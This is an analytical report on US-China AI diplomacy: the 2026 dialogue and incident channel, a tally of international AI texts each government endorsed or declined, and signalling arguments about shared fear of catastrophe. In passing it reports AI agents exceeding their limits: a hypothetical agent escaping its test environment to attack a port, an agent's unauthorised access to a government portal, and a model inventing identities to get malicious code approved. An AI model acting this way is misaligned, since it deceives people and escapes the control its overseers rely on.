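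Beijing did not confirm this. Its Foreign Ministry said on 26 September that it "respects" Trump's change of term and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Both phrases are polite ways of not adopting the term. The Chinese government kept writing "AI" in the eight-point list and did not mention the subject there, though the American fact sheet gives the impression that China had changed its terminology. Xi may have agreed in conversation that Americans could call the technology whatever they liked, which the White House then reported as a joint decision.

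Three days later, on 29 September, Trump signed an order requiring the US government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Chinese state television's *A "Turning Point" for AI in China and the US?* (CCTV News, 2026, in Chinese) reported the order but still used the ordinary Chinese term for AI to describe what the two governments had agreed.

### What the incident channel is for

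Bessent gave the fullest official explanation of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he wanted either side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models.

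Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on its own, and the agent escapes from the test environment and breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. Engineers at the port see an attack coming from American servers. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government. Within an hour, US officials could tell them that nobody had ordered the attack, identify the software and explain how to block it.

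Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same one. The company might also hesitate to tell Washington, and Washington might hesitate to tell Beijing, because a useful warning could reveal what the model can do and where its safeguards are weak. These problems would make the channel less reliable, but it would still have some value, because a government that had warned honestly about several small incidents would be easier to believe during a large one.

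Recent incidents show that the example is plausible. According to ChinaTechNews.com, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. CCTV News describes a US military case that CNN reported on 19 September. An intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and US forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report and found that it had been written with the help of AI.

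Many people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told CCTV News that he had discussed a similar idea, a practical and basic way for the two countries to make contact. The original, despite its name, was an encrypted telegraph link. American and Soviet representatives signed the agreement for it in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled, and it was working by August. The comparison illustrates the need for speed, but the 1963 link connected two leaders who could order a halt to whatever had gone wrong, while the person who can stop an AI system during an incident may be an engineer at a private company.

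Bessent also expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Both topics go beyond the September statements, in which the governments promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits. The second should be easy for Beijing to accept, since Xi himself had asked for human control. Testing could be harder, since China had declined a plan to share testing methods at the Seoul summit in 2024. But Beijing may find it easier to compare methods with one other government than to join a project designed by the United States and its allies.

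### What nobody has specified

The most obvious gap is the threshold for a warning. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. In the September trade talks, the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to threats to national security, but neither government used that phrase in the published clause. In the remarks Reuters reported, Bessent referred to "serious" incidents but gave no examples.

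It is therefore unclear which real events would qualify. The break-in at the Australian portal harmed neither China nor the United States, although Beijing might well want to know about an American agent that attacks government websites. The merchant ship case was serious, but it was a mistake by a military analyst using AI, and the two armed forces have agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication. The governments have not explained how that memorandum would relate to the AI channel.

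It is also unclear whether an attack counts as an incident involving a Chinese model if criminals in a third country download an open Chinese model, modify it and use it against American hospitals. Beijing might not know about the attack before Washington does.

Neither government has announced who would staff the channel. Messages could go to the White House, the Treasury or a technical agency, and the choice matters because a trade official may not be able to judge a report about a model that is copying itself. There is also no public information on whether the recipient of an alert would have to reply, share evidence, help stop the system or do anything at all. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give the other.

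Some of these details may exist in private, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. Governments have good reasons not to publish the contact points of an emergency line, and a precise public threshold might encourage officials to keep quiet about anything just below it.

It is unclear whether the channel has begun operating. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in a CCTV News report published on 5 October that he understood it had. He may be well informed, but he does not speak for either government. Five weeks later Bessent said the two sides had "agreed to establish" the channel, which suggests it was unfinished. On 23 November the Washington think tank Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the governments were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel.

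### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi held their own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit and the three-way talks with Vladimir Putin.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported the same day that the two leaders had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump reportedly said that they had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, but had not discussed a specific definition. The lack of a definition fits poorly with the White House's September claim that both leaders had adopted the term, though they could have adopted it without defining it.

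The report is weak evidence for a new agreement. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and neither government is known to have published a text on guardrails or listed them among the meeting's results. A journalist may have used the phrase to describe the dialogue and channel that the leaders had already accepted in September.

"Minimum guardrails" may also refer to the private understanding on military AI that Bessent described to CNBC the day after the meeting, which would count as a fairly minimal guardrail. BigGo Finance published its report before that interview, so it can't have taken the phrase from it, but both accounts could come from the same conversation. Without a Chinese statement or an American text, the phrase is best treated as an unconfirmed report.

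It is almost as unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. Before the summit, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the new dialogue, and The Korea Times had taken the November date to mean the leaders' meeting. If the presidents' conversation counts as the exchange, they kept the promise. But in an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) was still discussing what the dialogue should cover, and the photo caption described the next session as planned for that month.

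Neither government is known to have announced a separate session of officials by early December. Officials could have met without announcing it, but China's commerce ministry confirmed the September session within days, so its silence about November is mild evidence that no comparable session took place.

### Regulation, human control and chips

On 19 November, Trump rejected "robust regulation" of AI, which seems to contradict any plan for guardrails. But he also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Bloomberg. Xi had told him in September that people must keep control of AI.

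The two positions are closer than they sound. Trump was objecting to regulation, which usually means rules that companies have to follow. Xi had stated a principle without proposing a rule to enforce it. Trump's Treasury secretary also wants human judgment to stay "in command", so the administration apparently sees that aim as compatible with its dislike of regulation. A channel between governments doesn't regulate anyone either, which may be why Trump could accept it.

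Soon after the Washington summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". If American and Chinese officials agreed on how to test advanced models, many other countries would probably copy them. Kratsios might regard even a voluntary standard of that kind as a step toward global governance.

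The dispute over computing power continued alongside the talks. The tighter US rule on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In Washington, Xi had asked that the two countries not guard against each other, but the rule guards against China. Xi still met Trump, just as China had signed at Bletchley despite earlier chip restrictions.

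Bessent told his New York audience to have "no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said that their interests would not always coincide. An incident channel doesn't require shared interests, and it is most useful between governments that expect the worst of each other, because they are the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

### A concrete step or a promise to talk

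Chinese state media presented the September result as a success. CCTV News called the channel an important breakthrough that turned May's agreement in principle into a regular mechanism. A commentary by China Economic Net (2026, in Chinese) described it as a completely new and permanent platform for managing safety risks, and suggested using it to improve risk assessment and deal with sudden dangers. The Foreign Ministry used calmer language in its remarks, which The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported two days after the announcement.

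Independent observers were more restrained but also saw some value in the summit. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, concluded that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and found the Chinese statement "light on details". It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management showed an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized".

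There is a fairly strong case that this is the most concrete bilateral step so far. In Washington, Trump and Xi promised to create a channel that officials would have to staff and test, and they set a month for the next exchange. The principle on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima required no immediate action. Outsiders can also eventually find out, at least roughly, whether the channel was created and the exchange took place, which they can't do for a promise about nuclear command systems.

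One reason for scepticism about the new dialogue is that the talks Biden and Xi agreed to at Woodside took six months to begin and had no known second session. The new dialogue has begun faster, but it could stall in the same way. So far the two governments have committed only to exchanging views and building a channel whose rules are unknown. They have not promised to test a model, delay a release or report any particular kind of accident.

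Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such an agreement would go well beyond a hotline, whose warnings help only after something has gone wrong. It would also bring the talks close to the regulation that Trump opposes and the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

So far, the two governments have a concrete plan but are not known to have carried it out. Trump and Xi could announce more at their next meeting, which Reuters expected in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States is hosting that summit and has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

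## What separates the texts both governments accepted from those one refused?

The two governments have usually both accepted texts about civilian AI, but have rarely both accepted texts about military AI. Since January 2025, the United States has also tended to decline texts that support a role for the United Nations. No single explanation fits every choice the two governments have made.

The table lists the texts by date. Only the Council of Europe convention would create legal duties, so the last column shows political tasks and new bodies. The counts below exclude texts marked with a dash.

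| Date | Text | United States | China | Form of endorsement | Names catastrophic risk? | Task or body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Endorsed | Outside | Adoption by members | – | – |
| Jun 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | None |
| Nov 2021 | UNESCO ethics recommendation | Outside | Endorsed | Adoption by members | – | – |
| 2022 | US, British and French nuclear pledge | Endorsed | Outside | Joint promise | – | – |
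| Feb 2023 | REAIM Call to Action | Endorsed | Endorsed | List of supporters | No | None |
| Oct 2023 | G7 Hiroshima texts | Endorsed | Outside | Leaders' statement | – | – |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | List of supporters | Yes | None |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement | Endorsed | Probably outside | List of supporters | – | – |
| Nov 2023 | US declaration on military AI | Endorsed | Declined | List of supporters | No | Ten military measures |
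| Dec 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Endorsed | Declined | Recorded vote | No | UN report |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and annex | Endorsed | Outside | List of supporters | – | – |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Endorsed | Declined | List of supporters | Yes, as "severe" risks | Plan for risk thresholds |
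| Jul 2024 | UN resolution 78/311 (Chinese-led) | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | None |
| Sep 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Outside | Treaty signature | – | – |
| Sep 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Endorsed | Declined | List of supporters | Yes, nuclear use | Military measures |
| Sep 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | Plan for UN panel and dialogue |
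| Nov 2024 | Lima statement | Endorsed | Endorsed | Parallel readouts | Yes, nuclear use | None |
| Dec 2024 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Endorsed | Declined | Recorded vote | No | Consultations |
| Jan 2025 | AI Safety Report, first edition | Took part | Took part | Expert nominated | – | – |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declined | Endorsed | List of supporters | No | Support for UN panel and dialogue |
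| Feb 2025 | Paris declaration on AI weapons | Not known to have endorsed | Not known to have endorsed | List of supporters | – | – |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution 79/325 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | UN panel and dialogue |
| Nov 2025 | APEC texts, Gyeongju | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | None |
| Nov 2025 | G20 Johannesburg declaration | Declined | Endorsed | Adoption without the US | No | Help for African countries |
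| Dec 2025 | UN resolution 80/23, nuclear command | Declined | Declined | Recorded vote | Yes, nuclear use | Request for national policies |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Declined | Declined | Recorded vote | No | Step towards negotiations |
| Dec 2025 | UN resolution 80/58, military AI | Declined | Probably endorsed | Recorded vote | No | Informal talks |
| Feb 2026 | AI Safety Report, second edition | Declined | Took part | Expert nominated | – | – |
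| Feb 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action | Declined | Declined | List of supporters | Yes, loss of control | Optional military measures |
| Feb 2026 | Appointment of the UN panel | Declined | Endorsed | Recorded vote | No | UN panel |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | List of supporters | No | None |
| Jul 2026 | APEC texts, Chengdu | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | Policy discussions |
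| Sep 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Endorsed | Endorsed | Matching statements | No | Dialogue and channel |
| Nov 2026 | Paris Call | Declined | Probably outside | List of supporters | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | APEC texts, Shenzhen | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | None |
| Nov 2026 | Geneva decision on autonomous weapons | Endorsed | Endorsed | Consensus | No | Possible accord by 2028 |

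### How often they agreed

The US and China could both have endorsed 26 of these texts. Eight of the other 11 were open to only one of them. It is unclear whether France offered China the chance to endorse the 2025 declaration on AI weapons, and governments backed the AI Safety Report only by nominating an expert.

| Period | Both endorsed | Only the US | Only China | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
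| Before Trump's second term | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Since 20 January 2025 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

About half the texts in each period were endorsed by both governments. But the United States declined none of the first 12 texts and seven of the next 14, while China declined five of the first 12 and three of the next 14.

China very likely voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI, though this is an inference. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the five governments that voted against it and the five that abstained, and China is in neither group. China's delegation was present, since it abstained on two related resolutions at the same meeting.

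There are only twenty-six cases, and they are not independent. Three are yearly votes on autonomous weapons and three come from APEC, so the two governments have made closer to twenty separate choices. Reclassifying one or two of them would noticeably change the proportions, as would counting absences as refusals. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, describes China as having refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration, although the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session.

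The way the texts were adopted explains much of the agreement. Of the 14 that both governments endorsed, nine passed by consensus and two were bilateral, so each government could bargain over the wording. Either government could easily have left its name off the other three, which came from meetings in The Hague, Bletchley and New Delhi.

### The change of US administration

China endorsed the declarations from both the Bletchley and Paris summits, which belong to the same series, while the United States endorsed only the Bletchley declaration, which came out under Biden. These two cases cannot show whether the change of president or the change of text mattered more. Vance's remarks in Paris reflected Trump's domestic agenda, and the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* connects Vance's warning about censorship to Trump's executive order on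 free speech. But the organisers had also replaced a declaration on frontier risks with one on access and sustainability.

The UN resolutions on military AI are a better test, and they fit this explanation best. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both versions, as RSIS notes. The United States voted for the first in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, according to Klare. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation objected that the new resolution risked leading to "centralized control" over AI and over American "warfighters". The sponsors had added three days of informal talks in Geneva, which hardly seems enough to change the US vote without a change of policy in Washington.

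The change of US president explains the split over the UN scientific panel least well, because the Trump administration let the plan for the panel pass in August 2025 and voted against its members six months later. It also cannot explain why China endorsed the first REAIM text in 2023 and declined the second in 2024, since Biden was in office for both.

Trump's arrival may not explain every American refusal since 2025. Britain and France voted with the United States against the resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered that October for all three governments, repeated their 2022 promise of human control. The Trump administration thus reaffirmed a Biden-era promise while voting against the resolution.

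### Catastrophic risk or social aims

Perhaps the two governments can agree on disasters that would hurt both of them but split over everything else. Bletchley and Paris seem to support this. Washington refused the Paris declaration, which Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcomed as a shift away from talk of existential threats towards concerns such as sustainability and work.

Before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that adding subjects such as misinformation to the agenda could draw the summits into wider disputes over social media and make cooperation harder. Vance's complaint about European rules on misinformation supported their warning. They also acknowledged that a summit devoted only to safety could seem too negative.

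The Seoul Ministerial Statement fits this explanation least well. Ministers described severe risks in more detail than at Bletchley, but China declined the text. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) treats China's absence as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits. That seems right, but China accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons six months later, so the subject of catastrophe itself was probably not the limit. The New Delhi declaration fits almost as poorly, because the United States endorsed that text about sharing AI's benefits a year after refusing one in Paris.

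The texts are also hard to sort by subject. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments habitually pair AI's opportunities with its risks, even in the Bletchley Declaration, which praises AI's "enormous global opportunities" before warning of catastrophe.

Whether a text concerns civilian or military AI predicts joint acceptance much better. Both governments endorsed 11 of the 15 civilian texts but three of the 11 military ones. China declined seven military texts and one civilian text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Since January 2025, the United States has declined four of five military texts and three of nine civilian ones.

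Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a journalist at the official newspaper Beijing Daily. Jin argued that Washington wants to keep its lead in military AI, while China is catching up and needs room to develop its own systems. This is a commentator's account, not a government's. It is much harsher on the United States, but it gives both countries the same basic motive. That motive does not explain why the Biden administration endorsed every military text it was offered, though the administration may have considered them compatible with what the Pentagon was already doing.

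### Who wrote the text and who hosted the meeting

China's refusal to endorse the US declaration on military AI is the best example of a government avoiding its rival's text. China had endorsed similar principles in The Hague nine months earlier. The United States has likewise not supported China's plan for a world AI organisation.

But each government also co-sponsored the other's UN resolution in 2024, which is the clearest evidence against this explanation.

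Differences in who hosted explain little about China's reversal between the first two REAIM summits, since South Korea helped run both. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada lists Kenya and Singapore among the co-hosts of the second summit, so that summit was no more exclusively Western than the first.

It is harder to tell why Washington refused the French text but endorsed the Indian one, because both the host and the wording changed.

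The United States joined China in the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 and negotiated matching sentences with Beijing in September. Both events count against Jin's view that Washington was unwilling to write rules with countries like China and preferred small groups of allies, though that was a reasonable guess two weeks before the declaration.

The Trump administration's objection to the UN as a forum is better documented. When the United States voted against the resolution on military AI in 2025, it said it would welcome engagement with other nations "outside the UN". Three months later in A Coruña, it declined the REAIM text, which governments had negotiated outside the UN. The text's references to UN resolutions hardly seem enough to explain the refusal, so the forum seems to be one of several objections.

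Beijing's preference for the UN is not consistent either. According to Geopolitechs, Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña, called for supporting the UN's role and keeping weapons under human control at all times. Two months earlier, China had abstained on UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and on human control of nuclear command systems.

### How specific or costly the text was

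China's two REAIM decisions fit this explanation best, because the text became more demanding while the organisers, the subject and the US administration stayed largely the same. Lee reports in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives considered the Blueprint more "action-oriented" than the modest 2023 text. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* adds that the Blueprint included the need to stop terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. Similarly, China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the more specific Seoul Ministerial Statement.

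How much a text required does not explain the American choices. The United States refused the Paris declaration and endorsed the New Delhi one, though both required almost nothing. The September agreement fits this explanation worst, because both governments accepted an incident channel that officials would have to build and staff, which is more than most of the refused texts required.

How much a text would constrain a government may still matter, if that includes who can hold the government to its promises. In a bilateral channel, Washington and Beijing decide for themselves what to report. If they endorsed common thresholds or military standards, dozens of other governments could accuse them of falling short.

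Outside explanations of the refusals in A Coruña disagree about whether the text was too detailed or too vague. Yasmin Afina, the UN researcher, blamed governments' discomfort with detail. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", and that both powers considered the text incomplete and of limited value because it wasn't binding. Afina's account fits the record better, because China accepted the Call to Action and the New Delhi declaration, which are vaguer.

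### China's concern for sovereignty and equal access

Chinese officials usually present AI as a question of development and equality between states. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026) finds that Beijing promotes AI as a "development equaliser" that can narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Beijing also gives priority to sovereignty and state control and makes few commitments to individual rights.

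Some analysts suspect that China has motives beyond fairness. Basu (2026) argues in *China’s Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing wants global rules to reflect its authoritarian system at home, and that it supports the UN partly because it increasingly believes it can control the organisation. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) emphasise trade in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They argue that if other countries copy Chinese rules on training data and content, Chinese models will already comply, while American companies will have to adapt their models or leave the market. They concede that China’s engagement may so far be more performance than substance.

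The record of endorsements cannot show which of these motives is strongest, because they would all lead to nearly the same choices. A government would support UN texts on access to AI whether it sincerely wanted poorer countries to have the technology or wanted to sell it to them.

The UN panel fits the explanation best, because no host could exclude China. According to the United Nations, Uruguay expressed regret on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, after the United States called for a vote on the panel's members. Uruguay said the bloc had long wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance.

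The Bletchley Declaration fits this pattern least well, because Beijing signed it without getting the equal right to develop AI that Wu had asked for. Beijing's emphasis on access has also had limited success. Basu points out that developing countries have not backed Beijing's new institutions, even when they use its technology.

Sovereignty, once a distinctively Chinese concern, is now an American one too. When the United States voted on military AI in 2025, it called attempts to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The New Delhi declaration, which both governments endorsed, also mentions sovereignty. Such wording may now make agreement easier, since both governments can use it to resist outside control.

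### Two simple accounts that do not fit

China signed and the United States refused in four of the 26 cases. In one of these, the Johannesburg declaration, Washington declined because of a dispute with South Africa unrelated to AI. The United States signed and China refused in five cases, all before January 2025. The view that China signs and the United States refuses probably appeals to people because the two split so publicly in Paris.

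Whether a text mentions catastrophic risk does not explain which texts both governments accepted, either. On a generous reading, six of the 26 texts name such a risk. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the Lima statement, only the United States endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement and the REAIM Blueprint, and neither endorsed the UN resolution on nuclear command or the REAIM text from A Coruña. Both endorsed a larger share of the other texts, 12 of 20. This does not mean that warnings of catastrophe make joint endorsement less likely, because four of the six texts are also about military AI, on which the two governments rarely agree.

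A separate rule for each government works better than one rule for both. China usually declines texts on military AI, which account for seven of its eight refusals. The Trump administration usually declines texts that support a UN role in AI, which account for six of its seven. Both rules have exceptions, since China accepted the Lima statement and the United States did not block the UN panel in August 2025.

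Rules that fit 26 known cases are easy to find, so new cases will be a fairer test. The G20 summit in Miami in December 2026 may provide one. If the leaders consider a text on AI and growth that gives the UN no role, both governments should accept it.

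## Do joint endorsements show a shared fear of catastrophe?

Joint endorsements are weak evidence that both governments fear an AI catastrophe, because most of the texts required so little that an unworried government would have accepted them too. What each government tells its own regulators and companies is better evidence, and it suggests that both worry about terrorists and criminals using AI to build weapons or attack computer networks. The evidence that both fear losing control of AI is weaker, and most of the recent official warnings about this come from China.

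### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose Peru assures Chile that it has no plans to station AI-guided missiles near their border. A Peruvian government with such plans would give the same assurance, so Chile learns almost nothing. Scholars of international relations call this cheap talk, because a government loses nothing by making the statement and little by going back on it. If Peru instead sends a costly signal, such as inviting Chilean officers to inspect its border bases whenever they like, Chile learns much more, because a government with missiles to hide would probably not make the offer.

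*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a cost can separate sincere actors from bluffers if bluffers are unlikely to accept it. It traces the two classic mechanisms, sinking costs and tying hands, to a 1997 work by Fearon. A government sinks costs when it spends money upfront that it can't recover. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise in front of its own voters.

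CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI and describes two more kinds of cost. A government bears instalment costs in the future, as when it accepts regular checks on its AI systems. It bears reducible costs at the start but can recover them over time, as when it invests in models whose workings people can understand.

CSET counts votes in international bodies as a way for governments to tie their own hands, so endorsing a declaration carries some political risk. But a government loses face only if someone can show that it broke a promise, and the promises in most AI declarations are too vague for that.

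A government may fear catastrophe and still avoid measures that would put it at a disadvantage, so the absence of such measures does not prove that it is unworried. An American president who feared losing control of AI would hesitate to slow down American companies while Chinese ones carried on, and a Chinese leader would face the same problem.

### How much a signature should change an observer's mind

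Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be worried or unworried about an AI catastrophe. Suppose also that a worried government would sign a vague text with probability 0.9, and an unworried one with probability 0.7, since signing pleases the host and commits the government to nothing. Out of 100 worried and 100 unworried governments, 90 and 70 would sign, so 90 of the 160 signatories would be worried. A signature should therefore raise the observer's estimate that the government is worried from 0.5 to only about 0.56.

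A more demanding text might require a country to open its most advanced models to foreign inspectors. If worried governments would sign it with probability 0.5 and unworried ones with probability 0.1, then out of 100 governments of each kind, 50 worried and 10 unworried ones would sign. The estimated probability that a signatory is worried would rise to 0.83. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones.

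| Text | Worried governments that sign | Unworried governments that sign | Estimate after a signature | Estimate after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Costly | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

With these numbers, refusing the vague text is more revealing than signing it, because very few worried governments would refuse something so easy to sign. Refusing the demanding text is less revealing, because half of the worried governments would refuse it too. China's refusal in Seoul, where ministers planned common risk thresholds, is somewhat closer to refusing the demanding text, so it is not strong evidence that China is unconcerned.

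A refusal is evidence about whether a government fears catastrophe only if worried and unworried governments would refuse at different rates. The Paris statement of 2025 barely mentioned danger, and a group that warns of human extinction had urged governments not to sign it. If both kinds of government were equally likely to refuse, the American refusal leaves the estimated probability that the US government was worried at 0.5. The US decision not to be named on the second International AI Safety Report is somewhat stronger evidence because that report is about danger, but the administration was also leaving other international bodies at the time.

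The chance that both governments are worried is lower than the chance that a particular one is. If each government's worry is independent of the other's, the chance that both are worried starts at 0.25 and rises to about 0.32 when both sign the vague text, or to 0.69 when both sign the demanding one.

Counting signatures overstates the evidence for a shared fear of catastrophe, because a government that signs one text for appearances will probably sign the next for the same reason. If each signature were independent evidence, signing five vague texts would raise the estimated probability that one government fears catastrophe to 0.78. Most of the texts that both governments endorsed don't mention catastrophe.

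### What Chinese officials tell regulators and companies

China's most detailed official account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator.

Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the 2025 revision went much further on catastrophic risks than the first version. Its drafters warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and wanted developers to keep such sensitive material out of training data. They also called for people to have the final say at critical stages and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations.

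The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), says in its Chinese preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human foresight and control. It also adds a long appendix on the risks of AI agents. But it describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, so the drafters evidently don't think the danger justifies stopping.

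The framework is not binding and could be partly for show, since the 2025 revision came with an official English translation and the committee linked the first version to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic. The regulator released the 2025 revision during a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to new technical standards in China. A domestic audience makes the framework better evidence of official concern than a summit declaration, though the drafters cover nearly thirty risks and don't show which ones the leadership cares about most.

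According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the 2025 revision of the framework aims to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The regulator probably would not have published his commentary if it thought fears for humanity's survival were absurd.

At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely threat that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that he compared safety to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence.

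In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the official English text published by Xinhua. The Chinese version refers explicitly to "loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI. Xi had raised loss of control in January, but about future technologies in general.

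Practical measures are further behind. A standards body has published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they mention the risks of frontier AI only briefly. The same newsletter reports that a new AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*.

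Chinese regulators impose binding duties on AI companies. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a company offering a chatbot to the public has to file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with a provincial office. This gives officials more formal control over a product than a voluntary system would. But filing a chatbot does not prove that it can't help someone make a nerve agent, and Sheehan and Singer say that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content.

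Official testing is beginning to cover such dangers. In February 2026, a think tank under China's industry ministry added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*. The newsletter's September headline was that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. However, *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because its authors thought it unlikely in the near term.

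Restricting open models would be stronger evidence that Beijing fears catastrophe, because those models win Chinese companies users and influence abroad. The framework warned in 2025 that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but proposed little beyond closer assessment of security flaws. Xi still encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech. China introduced export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026, but Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight", meaning that Chinese companies could still publish models for anyone to download.

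### What the US government tests and what it says

The American evidence differs between presidents. In 2023 Biden ordered officials to assess whether AI could help people make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to write guidance on testing models. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but kept the government's testing institute, which his administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

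The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to win the AI race, but it also warned that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for these risks together with the companies that make them. It also called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check their customers, and recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems.

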